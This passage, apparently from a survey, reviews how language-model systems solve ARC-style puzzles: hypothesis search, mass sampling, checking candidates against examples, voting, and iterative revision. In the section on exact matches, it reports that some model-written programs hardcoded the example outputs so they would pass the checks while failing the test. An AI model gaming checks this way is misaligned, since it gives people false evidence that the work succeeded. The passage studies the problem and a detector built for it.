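English hypotheses helped more on simpler puzzles. On 100 List Functions tasks, GPT-4 solved 31% when answering directly, 59% when it wrote 64 programs, and 69% when it also wrote a separate English hypothesis for each program. On one-dimensional ARC puzzles, adding hypotheses raised the score from 61.1% to 73.1%. Hypotheses made no difference on text-editing tasks, where GPT-4 already solved 94.3% by writing programs without them.

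### The same pipeline beside human data

In September 2025, Parab and colleagues reran Hypothesis Search with the newer GPT-4o on the 100 list rules for which Rule and colleagues had human results. The pipeline predicted 48.7% of the outputs correctly, close to people's 52.1%. GPT-4o got 35.9% when it wrote a program directly, and Codex, an older OpenAI model for writing code, got 32.2%.

This comparison favours the pipeline, which could call the model up to 257 times for one prediction, while direct generation produced a single program with no revision. Wang and colleagues' comparison on List Functions used 64 programs on each side, so it is a better measure of what the English hypotheses add.

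To find out where the pipeline went wrong, Parab and colleagues had another language model compare its English hypotheses with the true rule. At least one of the 64 hypotheses was correct in 46.4% of trials. After GPT-4o condensed them into eight, this fell to 34.5%, so the summary step lost about a quarter of the successes. When a correct hypothesis survived, the pipeline predicted the next output correctly in 95.9% of cases. Coding therefore caused few failures here, though it was a serious obstacle on ARC.

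The 46.4% figure includes the early trials of each task, when GPT-4o had seen few or no examples and couldn't have known the rule, so it understates how well the model proposes rules once it has enough evidence.

When none of the 64 hypotheses was correct, the pipeline still predicted the next output in 37.0% of trials. In 793 of those 1,092 trials, the program had already failed at least one of the examples, so this result is weak evidence that the coding step can make up for bad hypotheses. Each trial tested only one new output, which a wrong rule can get right by luck. The evaluating model classified 45.4% of the programs that passed this test as not implementing the true rule. Some of people's correct answers may also have come from wrong rules, since Rule and colleagues scored people on single outputs too.

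When the hypothesis was wrong, revising the code produced a program that fitted all the examples in only 4.3% of cases. Parab and colleagues conclude that better hypotheses would improve the results more than any other change.

### Drawing thousands of samples

One way to find a better candidate program is to sample many more of them. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, Greenblatt (2024) had GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs for each ARC-AGI-1 task. The prompt showed the grids as images and as text, listed the connected shapes, and included worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. The system ran every program on the task's examples, kept the programs that got all of them right, and used their three most common outputs for the test input as its guesses.

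Greenblatt tested this on 100 tasks from the public evaluation set. With 1,024 programs per task, his first prompt solved 25% and his best one 30%. Doubling the number of programs from the best prompt raised the score to 34%, and each doubling generally added about three percentage points. Pooling the roughly 5,000 programs from all his prompts gave 37%.

For each unsolved or doubtful task, he then had GPT-4o write about 3,000 revisions of the 12 most promising programs, which brought the score to 50%. He estimated that reaching 50% without revision would have taken 100,000 programs per task.

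The post's title claimed a state-of-the-art ("SoTA") result, but commenters pointed out that an earlier system had scored about as well on the same public set. Greenblatt agreed and amended the post. ARC Prize later credited him with a score of 43% using 2,048 programs per task.

Greenblatt argues that his method would fail with thousands of random Python programs, so GPT-4o must learn something useful from the examples in its prompt. Chollet, quoted in a comment on Greenblatt's post, describes the same method as program search, in which the model's intuition narrows the search and the interpreter provides precision. They agree that the model's proposals make the search possible, but disagree about whether producing them counts as learning.

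### What more samples can and cannot reach

Suppose a model has probability $p$ of writing a correct program for a particular puzzle on each try. If the tries are independent, the probability that all $n$ of them fail is $(1-p)^n$, so the probability of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each sample independently has a probability $p$ = 1% of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is 63% with 100 samples and 99.3% with 500. Sampling can therefore turn a model that almost always fails into one that usually produces a correct program, though identifying that program among the samples is a separate problem. At $p$ = 0.01%, even 5,000 samples include a correct program only 39% of the time, and at $p$ = 0 no number of samples helps.

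The formula applies to one puzzle at a time, and putting a benchmark's average success rate into it gives too high a result. If a model never solves half of the puzzles and solves each of the others on 2% of tries, its average success rate is 1%. The formula then predicts that the model will solve 99.3% of the puzzles with 500 samples, although it can't solve more than 50%. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that using the average rate gives an upper bound whenever success rates differ between problems.

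These differences also explain why gains from sampling tend to be slow. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, often follows a form of power law as the number of samples grows. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) traces this to problems with success rates close to zero. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the result by averaging the formula over problems:

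$$1-\mathbb{E}\left[(1-p)^n\right] \approx 1 - C\,n^{-\alpha} \quad \text{for large } n$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over problems, and $C$ and $\alpha$ depend on how many problems are very hard. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, halving the share of unsolved problems takes four times as many samples. For a single problem with a fixed $p$, the probability of failure instead falls exponentially with the number of samples.

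Samples for the same puzzle can also be correlated if they share a mistake. Suppose 10% of a model's English hypotheses are correct, and 10% of the programs it writes from a correct hypothesis work. Each program then has a 1% chance of working. A hundred programs from a hundred separate hypotheses have a 63% chance of including one that works, but a hundred programs from a single hypothesis have only about a 10% chance, because they all fail if the hypothesis is wrong. Bay and Yearick measured almost no such correlation within a problem in records of ordinary repeated sampling, where each try starts again from the same prompt.

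Even independent samples can be too similar to be useful if a model keeps returning to the same few ideas. In *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction*, Lee, Koo and colleagues (2025) therefore ask the model to list several distinct algorithms in one answer and then write code for each. This produced at least one correct program for more tasks than repeated sampling did. *ARCANA* (2026) describes a system for ARC-AGI-2 that generates a pool of programs and keeps a subset chosen for both high probability and variety. Piriyakulkij and colleagues avoided models trained to reason at length because they argued that such training rewards a single best answer, whereas their method needs many plausible ones.

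A better model can raise $p$ on puzzles that would otherwise take far too long to solve by sampling. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* argues that more computing power couldn't have made GPT-4 perform as well as o3, a later reasoning model. Greenblatt's figures support this in practice. He estimated that his method would need about two million samples per task to reach 70%, and he doubted that the trend would continue that far.

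### Words, Python or a small language

The form of a hypothesis affects which rules are easy to propose. Hypotheses in English are concise, but they can leave out important details as well as irrelevant ones. For one ARC task, a person described a "color pattern on the left side", and GPT-4 wrongly took this to mean the first three columns. GPT-4's own hypothesis mentioned a 3-by-3 coloured square, which led to a correct program.

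A Python program must state every detail explicitly so that an interpreter can run it. But some rules that are easy to see are awkward to code, such as filling an irregular shape with an irregular pattern. Jeremy Berman, who built several leading ARC systems, later switched from Python to English instructions.

A small special-purpose language makes common operations short, so even a search without a language model can find useful programs. The winning program from the 2020 ARC competition solved 43 of Wang and colleagues' 100 tasks with such a search, almost as many as GPT-4 solved with hypotheses written by people. However, its author could study those public tasks while designing the language. Small languages also do less well outside the problems they suit. On the text-editing tasks, the best earlier system searched 50,000 candidates in a special-purpose language and solved 74.8%, while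 GPT-4 solved 94.3% with eight Python programs and two rounds of revision.

Another option is to write a plan in English and then turn it into code. In *From Reasoning to Generalization*, Lei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2025) compared this with writing only a plan or only code, on all 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1. They combined each of the three forms with three strategies (a single try, repeated sampling, and revision of earlier attempts) and ran the resulting nine solvers with four reasoning models. Sampling and revision stopped after 12 tries, or earlier if a solution fitted all the examples. When the solution was only a plan, the model itself had to apply it to the grids.

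Repeated sampling generally worked best. The last column below adds KAAR, a method Lei and colleagues designed to give the model prior knowledge:

| Model | Plan only | Python only | Plan, then Python | Plan, then Python, with KAAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 23.75% | 32.5% | 30.75% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 10.0% | 14.75% | 16.75% | 21.75% |
| QwQ-32B | 11.25% | 13.5% | 14.25% | 21.0% |
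| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 4.25% | 7.25% | 7.75% | 12.75% |

Every model did better with code than with a plan alone. The benefit of planning before coding is much less clear. With planning, three of the models solved between two and eight more tasks out of 400, while o3-mini solved seven fewer. When the models had only a single try, planning made all four slightly worse.

For the two strongest models, programs that fitted the examples were more likely to solve the test if the model had planned first. When o3-mini wrote Python directly, it fitted all the examples on 52.5% of tasks, and about 60% of those programs also solved the test. When it planned first, it fitted the examples on only 35.5% of tasks, but about 82% of those programs solved the test.

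### Adding knowledge in stages

KAAR, short for Knowledge Augmentation for Abstract Reasoning, changes the puzzle's description before the model proposes a rule. A model given a grid as rows of digits may not identify the objects in it. KAAR uses ordinary image-processing code to find them and adds the results to the prompt in stages.

KAAR's first stage lists the objects and their cells. If the model can't find a program that fits the examples within four tries, it adds the objects' shapes, positions, symmetries and sizes, along with counts such as the most common colour. After four more failures, KAAR asks the model to choose from ten types of action, such as moving or recolouring, and to work out the details. For a recolouring task, the model decides which objects change, to what colour and under what condition.

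There are several ways to divide a grid into objects. For example, cells of the same colour might count as one object only if they share an edge, or also if they touch at a corner. KAAR tries these definitions in turn, starting with the simplest, and goes through all the stages for each.

KAAR raised scores by 4.25 to 6.75 percentage points over planning and coding without it. Lei and colleagues describe both methods as having 12 tries, but their published algorithm allows KAAR up to 12 for each definition of an object, so some of the gain could come from extra tries. They probably don't explain all of it, because the solver without KAAR had stopped improving much by about the eighth try. Adding the knowledge in stages also seems to matter, since presenting it all at once lowered the scores of the three models tested by 2.75 to 3.75 points.

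The gains fit the idea that KAAR helps models recognize objects. With KAAR, QwQ-32B solved 14.5 percentage points more of the tasks that involve moving something. On tasks that involve extending shapes or lines, which often depend on individual cells, no model gained more than 2.3 points. KAAR also helped little with large grids, which contain too many objects or very big ones. Without KAAR, o3-mini solved only three tasks whose grids averaged more than 400 cells, and QwQ-32B solved none.

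KAAR's preference for simple definitions can also cause errors. In one task, the test grid contains an object whose cells touch only at the corners. KAAR found a program that fitted all the examples by joining cells only along their edges, so it never tried the definition the test required, which also joins cells at their corners.

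## Checking: what running a candidate does and does not establish

A program can reproduce every example and still get the test wrong, as KAAR's mistake with the corner-touching cells shows. Running a program establishes what it outputs for the inputs tried, but not whether its outputs for other inputs are right. A pass is stronger evidence that the program is right when the comparison is stricter and when fewer wrong rules would also have passed.

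### Exact matches and partial scores

The strictest check runs a program on every example input and requires each output to match the given one exactly. If the program fails, the check identifies the failed examples, and the solver can compare their expected and actual outputs.

A program can pass this check without containing a rule. In three months of work on ARC-AGI-2, described in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, Trelis found that about 5 to 20% of the programs that models wrote had output grids stored in them. In the worst cases, the program listed the output for each example input, so it could score 100% on the examples but usually failed on the test. A simple text search missed many of these programs, so the team built a small classifier to detect them. They gave the detected programs less weight instead of discarding them because a few led to correct answers.

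Exact match also gives every failing program the same score, whether it is nearly right or nonsense. Partial scores are meant to separate these cases, for example by counting the examples a program gets right or the share of cells that are correct. The share of correct cells is easy to compute but can be badly misleading. Suppose the rule moves one coloured cell in a 10-by-10 grid. A program that returns the input unchanged gets 98 of the 100 cells right. But if the correct output has alternating red and blue columns, a program that starts with the wrong colour gets every cell wrong, although one small edit would fix it. Trelis calls this kind of score a "crude proxy" but found nothing better.

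A candidate that fails an example doesn't always fail the test, either. *MADIL* (2025) describes an ARC system that searches for short descriptions of the grids without using a language model. On two tasks, it predicted the test output correctly even though its rule fitted only one of the two examples.

### When the model applies its own rules

Without an interpreter, the language model has to work out for itself what its rule predicts. *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tested how well GPT-4 does this on List Functions and three other sets of puzzles. In ACRE, the solver works out which objects switch on a light. In MiniSCAN, it translates made-up words into sequences of colours. MiniARC has ARC-like puzzles on 5-by-5 grids.

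The loop was much like that of Hypothesis Search. GPT-4 proposed five rules per round for up to three rounds, revising only the best rule from each. For List Functions and MiniARC, it translated its English rules into Python, while the rules for ACRE and MiniSCAN had a fixed format that ordinary software could apply.

Qiu and colleagues then compared two ways of applying the final rules to new inputs. The table shows the share of tasks on which every new input was answered correctly:

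| Puzzles | GPT-4 answers directly | GPT-4 applies its own rules | Interpreter applies the same rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACRE | 28.0% | 47.0% | 59.0% |
| MiniSCAN | 0.0% | 0.0% | 85.0% |
| List Functions | 39.6% | 50.0% | 61.2% |
| MiniARC | 13.8% | 5.4% | 14.6% |

The rules were therefore often good, but GPT-4 applied them unreliably. Asking it to reason step by step didn't close the gap. GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and LLaMA2-70B also generally did worse when they applied their own rules.

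The MiniSCAN result looks more extreme than it is, because a single error on a task's ten new inputs counts as failure. GPT-4 got 67.6% of the individual inputs right, and the interpreter got 93.3%. If errors were independent, a solver with 67.6% accuracy would get all ten right only about 2% of the time.

Qiu and colleagues take the gap as a sign that models don't understand their own rules. But on List Functions and MiniARC, GPT-4 translated those rules into working Python, which requires some understanding of them. Its main weakness on those tasks may have been making mistakes when carrying out the steps.

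### Reasoning models

More recent models are much more consistent when they state a rule and apply it in the same answer. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three reasoning models 480 puzzles from ConceptARC, a simpler relative of ARC-AGI-1. Each model had to return a rule in English along with the output grid. The researchers judged that the rule matched the grid in 98.1% of cases for o3, 94.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 92.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, excluding unclear rules and badly formatted grids.

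This test was easier than Qiu's because the models could run Python and could also have adjusted the rule to fit a grid they had already worked out. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models in general can't follow their own rules.

In *MatheMagic*, O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025) found the opposite pattern when they changed the rules of arithmetic, for example by making the plus sign mean multiplication. Qwen2.5 72B answered 81.7% of questions correctly when told the rule, but only 51.3% when it had to infer the rule from 512 examples. These rules are short and easy to apply, whereas MiniSCAN's have to be applied repeatedly, so the difficulty of inferring a rule and of applying it depends heavily on the puzzle. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) also questions whether reasoning models are better at proposing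 rules. On one hidden rule in a chess-like game, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55 to 65%, while the reasoning models from the same families scored below 25%.

Models are less consistent when they use a rule in separate conversations. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. Besides solving each puzzle, a model had to write its rule as a program, recognise valid examples, create a new one, repair a faulty one, and work back from an output to a possible input. The three proprietary models solved 84 to 89% of the puzzles in the usual way, but the five models passed all five additional tests on only 21 to 58% of puzzles.

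Models often contradicted their own program even when the program was correct. However, every request started a new conversation, so the model had to infer the rule again each time. Some contradictions may come from the model inferring a different rule rather than misapplying the same one.

Acting on a rule over several steps adds more chances for error. In the text games of *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini was better at naming the right item or procedure than at carrying out the solution. Qwen3.5-27B showed the same gap on tasks about object attributes, but on tasks about procedures it was better at carrying out the solution than at naming the procedure.

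Even a small error rate makes checking less reliable when a model applies the rule instead of an interpreter, which doesn't make these mistakes. If the model misapplies a correct rule on 5% of examples, and the errors are independent, the rule passes a check on three examples only 86% of the time.

### Several rules fit the same examples

Even a perfect interpreter can't determine which of several programs that fit the examples is right. *Searching Latent Program Spaces* (2024) points out that if programs can be arbitrarily complex, some program will fit any set of examples, whether or not it is the true rule. This problem, called underdetermination, also affects wrong answers. LeGris and colleagues found a median of two different programs for each distinct human error they could reproduce.

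A simplicity prior is one way to choose. Suppose that exactly two programs reproduce every example pair, program A with a length of 12 bits and program B with a length of 15 bits. A bit is a single binary digit. If the prior probability of a program is proportional to $2^{-\text{length}}$, each additional bit halves it. Both programs have a likelihood of 1, so only the priors matter:

$$\frac{P(A \mid d)}{P(B \mid d)} = \frac{2^{-12}}{2^{-15}} = 2^3 = 8$$

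Since either A or B must be right in this example, A has a probability of 8/9, or about 89%, and B has a probability of 1/9, or about 11%.

If the programs disagree on the test input, a solver with one attempt should submit A's output. With two attempts, it can submit both outputs and is sure to be right. Adding a third candidate of 16 bits changes the probabilities to about 84%, 11% and 5%, so two attempts would succeed about 95% of the time. The second attempt helps only if it contains a different grid, so the solver should choose between outputs, not programs. In *MADIL*, extra attempts made a modest difference, since 53 of the 57 solved tasks needed only the first.

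These probabilities are only as good as the prior, and a program's length depends on the language. Python can find the largest number with `max(x)`, but finding a shape that is out of place takes many more lines. In one ConceptARC puzzle described by Beger and colleagues, the solver must recolour cells whose colour is out of place. o3 instead looked for the colour with the larger number, which happened to give the right result in both examples. Swapping the colour numbers would break o3's rule. In a language with built-in operations for shapes and positions, the intended rule might be the shorter one.

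A system can also choose a shorter rule because the examples don't vary enough. If a shape always moves four cells before reaching the edge, "move four cells" fits as well as "move to the edge". *Program Synthesis using Inductive Logic Programming for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2024) describes a program that repeats a movement often enough for the example grids but would stop too early on a longer test grid. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet suggested ranking candidate programs by simplicity or by a likelihood learned from earlier solutions, but he didn't expect the simplest program that fits the examples to generalise well.

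### How often a pass is false

A false pass is a program that reproduces all the examples but fails the hidden test. In *MADIL*, about 18% of the rules that fitted all the examples were false passes. The rate was about 9% in Li and colleagues' study. Lei and colleagues' results for o3-mini imply a rate of about 18% with planning and 40% without. These studies used different tasks and ways of generating programs, so there is no single false-pass rate for ARC.

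The rate also depends on how hard the puzzle is for the model, and a pass is weaker evidence when correct programs are rare. Suppose 1% of a model's programs are correct and another 0.1% are wrong but fit all the examples. About 9% of the passing programs are then wrong. On a harder puzzle, where only 0.01% are correct and the same 0.1% pass by accident, about 91% of the passing programs are wrong. Drawing more samples produces more passing programs but doesn't change these proportions.

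A wrong rule can also pass a single hidden test by luck. Beger and colleagues describe a puzzle whose answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent colours, sort them by number and take the second one, which happened to be the right colour. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or relied on an unintended pattern, compared with about 7% for people. The human figure is less certain because about 19% of the rules people gave for correct answers were missing or unclear.

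More test inputs make lucky successes less likely. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) introduced 1,600 new puzzles with ten test inputs each. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one test input on 93.21% of the puzzles, but all ten on only 23.17%. A score based on one test input would have hidden this inconsistency. The model answered directly without writing a program, so some of the failures may be slips in applying the right rule.

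Extra tests must also be fair. One ARC puzzle discussed in *PotARCin* has 3-by-3 grids in which the position of a grey cell determines the colour of its row. An existing generator of extra examples extends the puzzle to wider grids by dividing each row into three regions. This rule fits the original examples, but Beger and colleagues argue that a solver would have little reason to infer it.

When a solver can ask for more observations, it can look for cases that expose false passes. In one *CodeARC* (2025) example, a model must reconstruct a hidden Python function that checks whether a list contains duplicates. Its first program passed the given examples but failed on a list with elements of an unusual type, for which the hidden function raises an error. The model used this counterexample to write a correct program. A solver can't request more observations in an ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 puzzle,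 but in a game an agent can collect them by taking more actions, and use replay verification to test its program against everything it has recorded.

### Voting over outputs

When no further observations are available, a solver can run all the passing programs on the test input and submit the grids that the most programs produce. Greenblatt's system worked this way. Trelis describes a similar system, SOAR, in which programs that fit more examples count for more.

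Voting works if correct programs agree with one another more often than wrong ones do. Correct programs should produce the same grid even though their code may look very different, while wrong programs can fail in many ways. Suppose 20 programs pass: nine produce one grid, four produce another, and the other seven each produce a different grid. Choosing a program at random gives the most common grid 45% of the time, whereas voting always picks it.

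Voting also has a Bayesian justification. If a model samples programs from its prior and the check removes those that fail, the remaining programs occur in proportion to their posterior probability. The share of votes for a grid then estimates the probability that it is correct, assuming the prior is good. Voting can therefore favour a different answer from the shortest program's. In the earlier example, suppose ten different 15-bit programs fit the examples and all give the same output. Each has one eighth of the weight of the 12-bit program, but together they have 10/8, so their output has a probability of about 56%.

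Voting can't correct a mistake that most of the programs share. If a model consistently misidentifies an object, the wrong answer may win by a large margin. Voting also depends on having good candidates. When Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4 answer List Functions tasks directly, without stating or testing rules, the majority of five answers had a task accuracy of 38.0%, compared with 39.6% for a single answer.

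### Noisy observations

Checking for an exact match relies on every example being correct. Qiu and colleagues introduced errors by changing one or two numbers in the output of one of the eight List Functions examples. Even with the full loop of proposing, testing and revising, Claude 2's task accuracy fell from 36.0% to 13.2%, and GPT-3.5's fell from 35.6% to 15.6%. A correct rule fails the faulty example, so the check rejects it, while a rule with a special case for that example passes.

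One solution is to count the cost of errors along with the length of the rule. Minimum description length chooses the hypothesis $h$ that minimises

$$L(h) + L(d \mid h)$$

where $L(h)$ is the length of the hypothesis in bits and $L(d \mid h)$ is the number of bits needed to record the data once the hypothesis is known. Suppose a 12-bit rule explains seven of eight examples, and correcting its prediction for the eighth takes 10 bits. The total is 22 bits. A 30-bit rule that fits all eight examples is 8 bits longer in total, so the simpler rule is $2^8$, or 256, times as probable. With more errors, the corrections would eventually cost more than the longer rule.

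### Comparing rendered images

A rendered image rarely matches its target exactly, because a small difference in lighting changes most of the pixels. *Vision-as-Inverse-Graphics Agent via Interleaved Multimodal Reasoning* (Yin, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents VIGA, a system that reconstructs a scene as a program for the 3D graphics software Blender. A language model that can interpret images takes the target picture as input and writes code to place objects, lights and a camera. Blender renders the scene, and the model then inspects the result, describes the most important differences in words and edits the code.

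The model can move the camera or zoom in without changing the scene, which helps it find errors that one view would hide. It also keeps a record of its recent programs and their results. In one example, a basketball overlaps a table. The model compares earlier attempts that placed the ball at heights of 0.7 and 0.8, and chooses 0.75.

Yin and colleagues tested VIGA on 27 Blender tasks and scored the results by pixel difference, by CLIP (a neural network that compares the content of images), and by GPT-4o's ratings of accuracy and quality. With GPT-4o as the model, VIGA reduced the pixel difference on camera adjustment tasks from 48.16 for a single attempt to 8.56. But VIGA had up to ten rounds, so the improvement reflects the whole process, including the extra tries.

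A fairer comparison is with BlenderAlchemy, an earlier system that also revises its programs but doesn't keep a memory of previous attempts. Here the three measures disagree:

| Task | System | Pixel difference (lower is better) | CLIP difference (lower is better) | GPT-4o's rating (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera adjustment, one candidate per step | BlenderAlchemy | 10.62 | 17.68 | 1.75 |
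| Camera adjustment, one candidate per step | VIGA | 8.56 | 18.19 | 1.44 |
| Editing from a fixed view, four candidates per step | BlenderAlchemy | 1.95 | 2.47 | 3.53 |
| Editing from a fixed view, four candidates per step | VIGA | 2.94 | 3.50 | 3.83 |

VIGA was better on most of the other comparisons, but these two show that the choice of measure can change the winner. Pixel differences penalise changes in style that don't matter for the task, and many of the target images were deliberately altered in style. A model's rating can ignore style but depends on the model's visual accuracy. When Beger and colleagues presented their puzzles to reasoning models as images, between 49% and 77% of the answers contained a visual error, such as the wrong grid size. The system's final CLIP score is not an independent check, because the system also uses CLIP to choose among its four candidates.

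Rendering also shows whether a program works at all. On a test of making presentation slides, Yin and colleagues report an average improvement of 117% over single attempts. Most of this comes from Qwen3-8B, whose overall score rose from 6.0 to 32.8. The other three models improved by 2.5 to 18.1%. For Qwen3-8B, the loop mainly repaired broken code. The share of its programs that ran successfully rose from 10% to 54%, but its quality score barely changed, from 60.5 to 60.8.

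A reconstruction can match an image perfectly and still be wrong, because a small object near the camera can look the same as a large one farther away. Moving the camera around the reconstruction can reveal objects that overlap or float, but only another view of the original scene can show which distance is right.

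## Revising: feedback, search and training on the results

A solver that finds an error in a program can discard the program or try to repair it. Language models make repair practical because they can read a program alongside its wrong outputs and write a new version. Repeating this step amounts to a search, and researchers can then train the model on the record of that search, including the failed attempts.

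### One revision step

*Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) shows a complete revision of a program for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. Each input is a 3-by-3 grid, and each output is made of nine 3-by-3 blocks. Wherever the input has a coloured cell, the matching block of the output contains a copy of the whole input. The other blocks are empty.

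The model's program coloured the right blocks but filled each one with a solid colour. This is what it produced for the top-left block in the second example:

| Input | Correct block | Program's block |
|---|---|---|
| [[4, 0, 4], [0, 0, 0], [0, 4, 0]] | [[4, 0, 4], [0, 0, 0], [0, 4, 0]] | [[4, 4, 4], [4, 4, 4], [4, 4, 4]] |

The revision prompt contained the five examples, the program, the grid it had produced for each example, and a note that all five grids were wrong. It also included the program's output for the test input, with a warning that nobody knew whether this output was correct. The model returned a complete new program, which copies the input into each block that the old program had filled with one colour.

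A proposer draws a program $f$ from the distribution $P(f \mid x_{\text{train}}, y_{\text{train}}, x_{\text{test}})$. A reviser draws a new program $f^{+}$ from

$$P(f^{+} \mid f,\ f(x_{\text{train}}),\ x_{\text{train}},\ y_{\text{train}},\ x_{\text{test}})$$

The same language model can both propose programs and revise them. For revision, the prompt also includes an earlier program and its outputs. Pourcel and colleagues leave out programs that crash on any of the inputs, because a wrong grid gives the model more information about what to fix.

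A revision gives the model a second try at the puzzle as well as feedback, so a better answer doesn't prove that the feedback helped. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes a study of small code models that used a placebo to separate the two effects. The study treats a failed test as a counterexample to the program, and argues that feedback should get credit only for how much more the counterexample helps than seeing the problem again.

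### Repairing a program or starting again

Every revision uses up an attempt that could have gone to a new program. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) compared repairing programs with writing new ones at equal budgets, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on programming problems. It was hard to predict when repair would do better. The variety of the initial programs mattered more than the variety of the repairs.

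Each new program also adds less as the total grows. At the rate Greenblatt found, going from 1,000 to 2,000 programs adds about three percentage points, but going from 4,000 to 5,000 adds only about one. Trelis argues that revising programs is worthwhile once it adds more than generating the same number of new ones would. It expects this to happen only after hundreds or thousands of programs per task.

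The solver must also choose which program to revise. The one that passes the most tests may not improve with further revision. *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compares this choice to picking between slot machines with unknown payouts, where every new program adds another machine. Its method, REx, draws a random score for each program and revises the one with the highest score. Scores tend to be higher for programs that pass more tests and lower for those already revised many times. REx therefore revises the leading program most often, but it sometimes revises others.

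The share of tests a program passes is a rough guide to how close it is to being right. A program with one small error may pass just as many tests as a program with several interacting errors. On an ARC puzzle with three examples, the share of examples solved can take only four values.

Sharony, Greenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Make Every Expansion Count*, trained a small language model to make this choice from more information. Their system, CodeTriage, repairs ordinary Python programs. The main model describes several possible edits without carrying them out, and the small model reads each description together with the test results. It then predicts how many revisions each edit would need to lead to a working program. If $F(m)$ is the predicted probability of success within $m$ revisions, and the search allows $b$ more revisions in a row, the edit's priority is

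$$s = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{m=1}^{b} F(m)$$

Suppose $b$ is 3. An edit with a 40% chance of working immediately, and no chance later, has a priority of (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4)/3 = 0.4. An edit that can't succeed until the third revision, but then has a 60% chance, has a priority of (0 + 0 + 0.6)/3 = 0.2. CodeTriage tries the first edit sooner because finding out whether it works takes fewer revisions.

On problems it had not seen in training, CodeTriage needed an average of 11.5 revisions to find a fix, 21% fewer than the best competing method. Every case in this test had a reachable fix, so the figure measures only speed. Sharony and colleagues also tested CodeTriage with eleven other repair models, including on programs that might have no reachable fix. With a limit of 16 revisions, it repaired 84.8% of the programs, compared with 83.8% for REx. Better choices therefore saved some attempts but led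 to few additional repairs.

### Evolving programs, then instructions

Jeremy Berman's ARC systems use ideas from evolution to revise programs over several generations. *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* describes the 2024 version, which starts by having Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 write 50 Python programs. If none of them fits all the examples, the model writes another 200. A program's main score is the number of examples it reproduces exactly. Its secondary score counts the correct cells in the other examples.

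The system stops as soon as a program reproduces every example. Otherwise it asks for ten revisions of each of the ten best programs. It then asks for five revisions of each of the five best results, and repeats this step once. At the end, it submits the outputs of the two best programs that give different answers on the test grid.

Selecting only the best programs can discard an idea that the solution needs. In Berman's illustration, 30 programs solve only the first two of a puzzle's three examples, and one program solves only the third. If the ten best programs become parents, the one that solves the third example is excluded. Berman therefore ran a second track alongside the first, with prompts that combine several parents, including the best programs for each example, so that the model can try to combine their ideas.

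Pooled prompts are longer, so they cost more, and models tend to attend less to any one part of a long prompt. Berman points out that if a pooled prompt costs twice as much but is only 30% more accurate, running the cheaper prompt twice may be better. The two tracks together could produce up to 500 programs per task.

Berman tested whether revising programs over several generations helps, using 60 public training tasks and 200 programs per task in each condition. Writing all 200 from scratch solved 42 tasks, while writing 50 and then revising over three more generations solved 45. That difference could easily be chance. The first 50 programs solved 26 of the 45 tasks, and the revisions solved the other 19. But 150 more new programs would probably have solved most of those 19 too, since writing all 200 from scratch solved almost as many tasks overall. Berman noticed that revision helped most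 when many programs produced outputs with only one or two wrong cells.

This system scored 53.6% on ARC-AGI-1's public leaderboard in December 2024, up from Greenblatt's 43%. The leaderboard's rules limited spending on commercial models to $10,000 for 500 tasks, or an average of $20 per task.

In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* (2025), Berman replaced the Python programs with English instructions and switched to xAI's Grok-4. The model writes 30 sets of instructions, and other copies of it apply each set to the example inputs. If no set reproduces every example, the model revises each of the five best once, using a prompt that includes the instructions, the grids they led to, the correct grids and a diagram marking the differences. If that fails too, a pooled prompt produces five more sets, for a maximum of 40.

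| | 2024 system | 2025 system |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Grok-4 |
| Form of the rule | Python | English |
| Who or what applies the rule | Interpreter | Grok-4 |
| Most candidates per task | 500 | 40 |
| ARC-AGI-1 score | 53.6% | 79.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 score | not reported | 29.4% |

The 2025 system cost $8.42 per task on ARC-AGI-1, compared with about $200 per task for an early version of OpenAI's o3, which had scored 75.7%. The previous best score on ARC-AGI-2 was 25%.

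Berman made the change because he considered many ARC-AGI-2 rules too complicated to write neatly in Python. They depend on context and on recognising subtle patterns, so the programs are long and break easily. The drawback is that Grok-4, unlike an interpreter, can misapply a correct instruction.

The scores don't show how much English helped, because Berman changed the model at the same time. Trelis notes that another researcher reached almost 30% on ARC-AGI-2 by having Grok-4 write Python, so the stronger model probably accounts for much of the improvement. When Trelis tried English instructions with OpenAI's much smaller GPT-OSS-20B, they worked on easy ARC-AGI-1 tasks but not on ARC-AGI-2.

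### Guiding a conventional search

Each revision in these systems requires another call to a language model. Another approach avoids these repeated calls by asking the model for programs once, then using ordinary search software to find a correct one. The software can test hundreds of thousands of candidates, using the model's programs, even wrong ones, as a guide to where to start.

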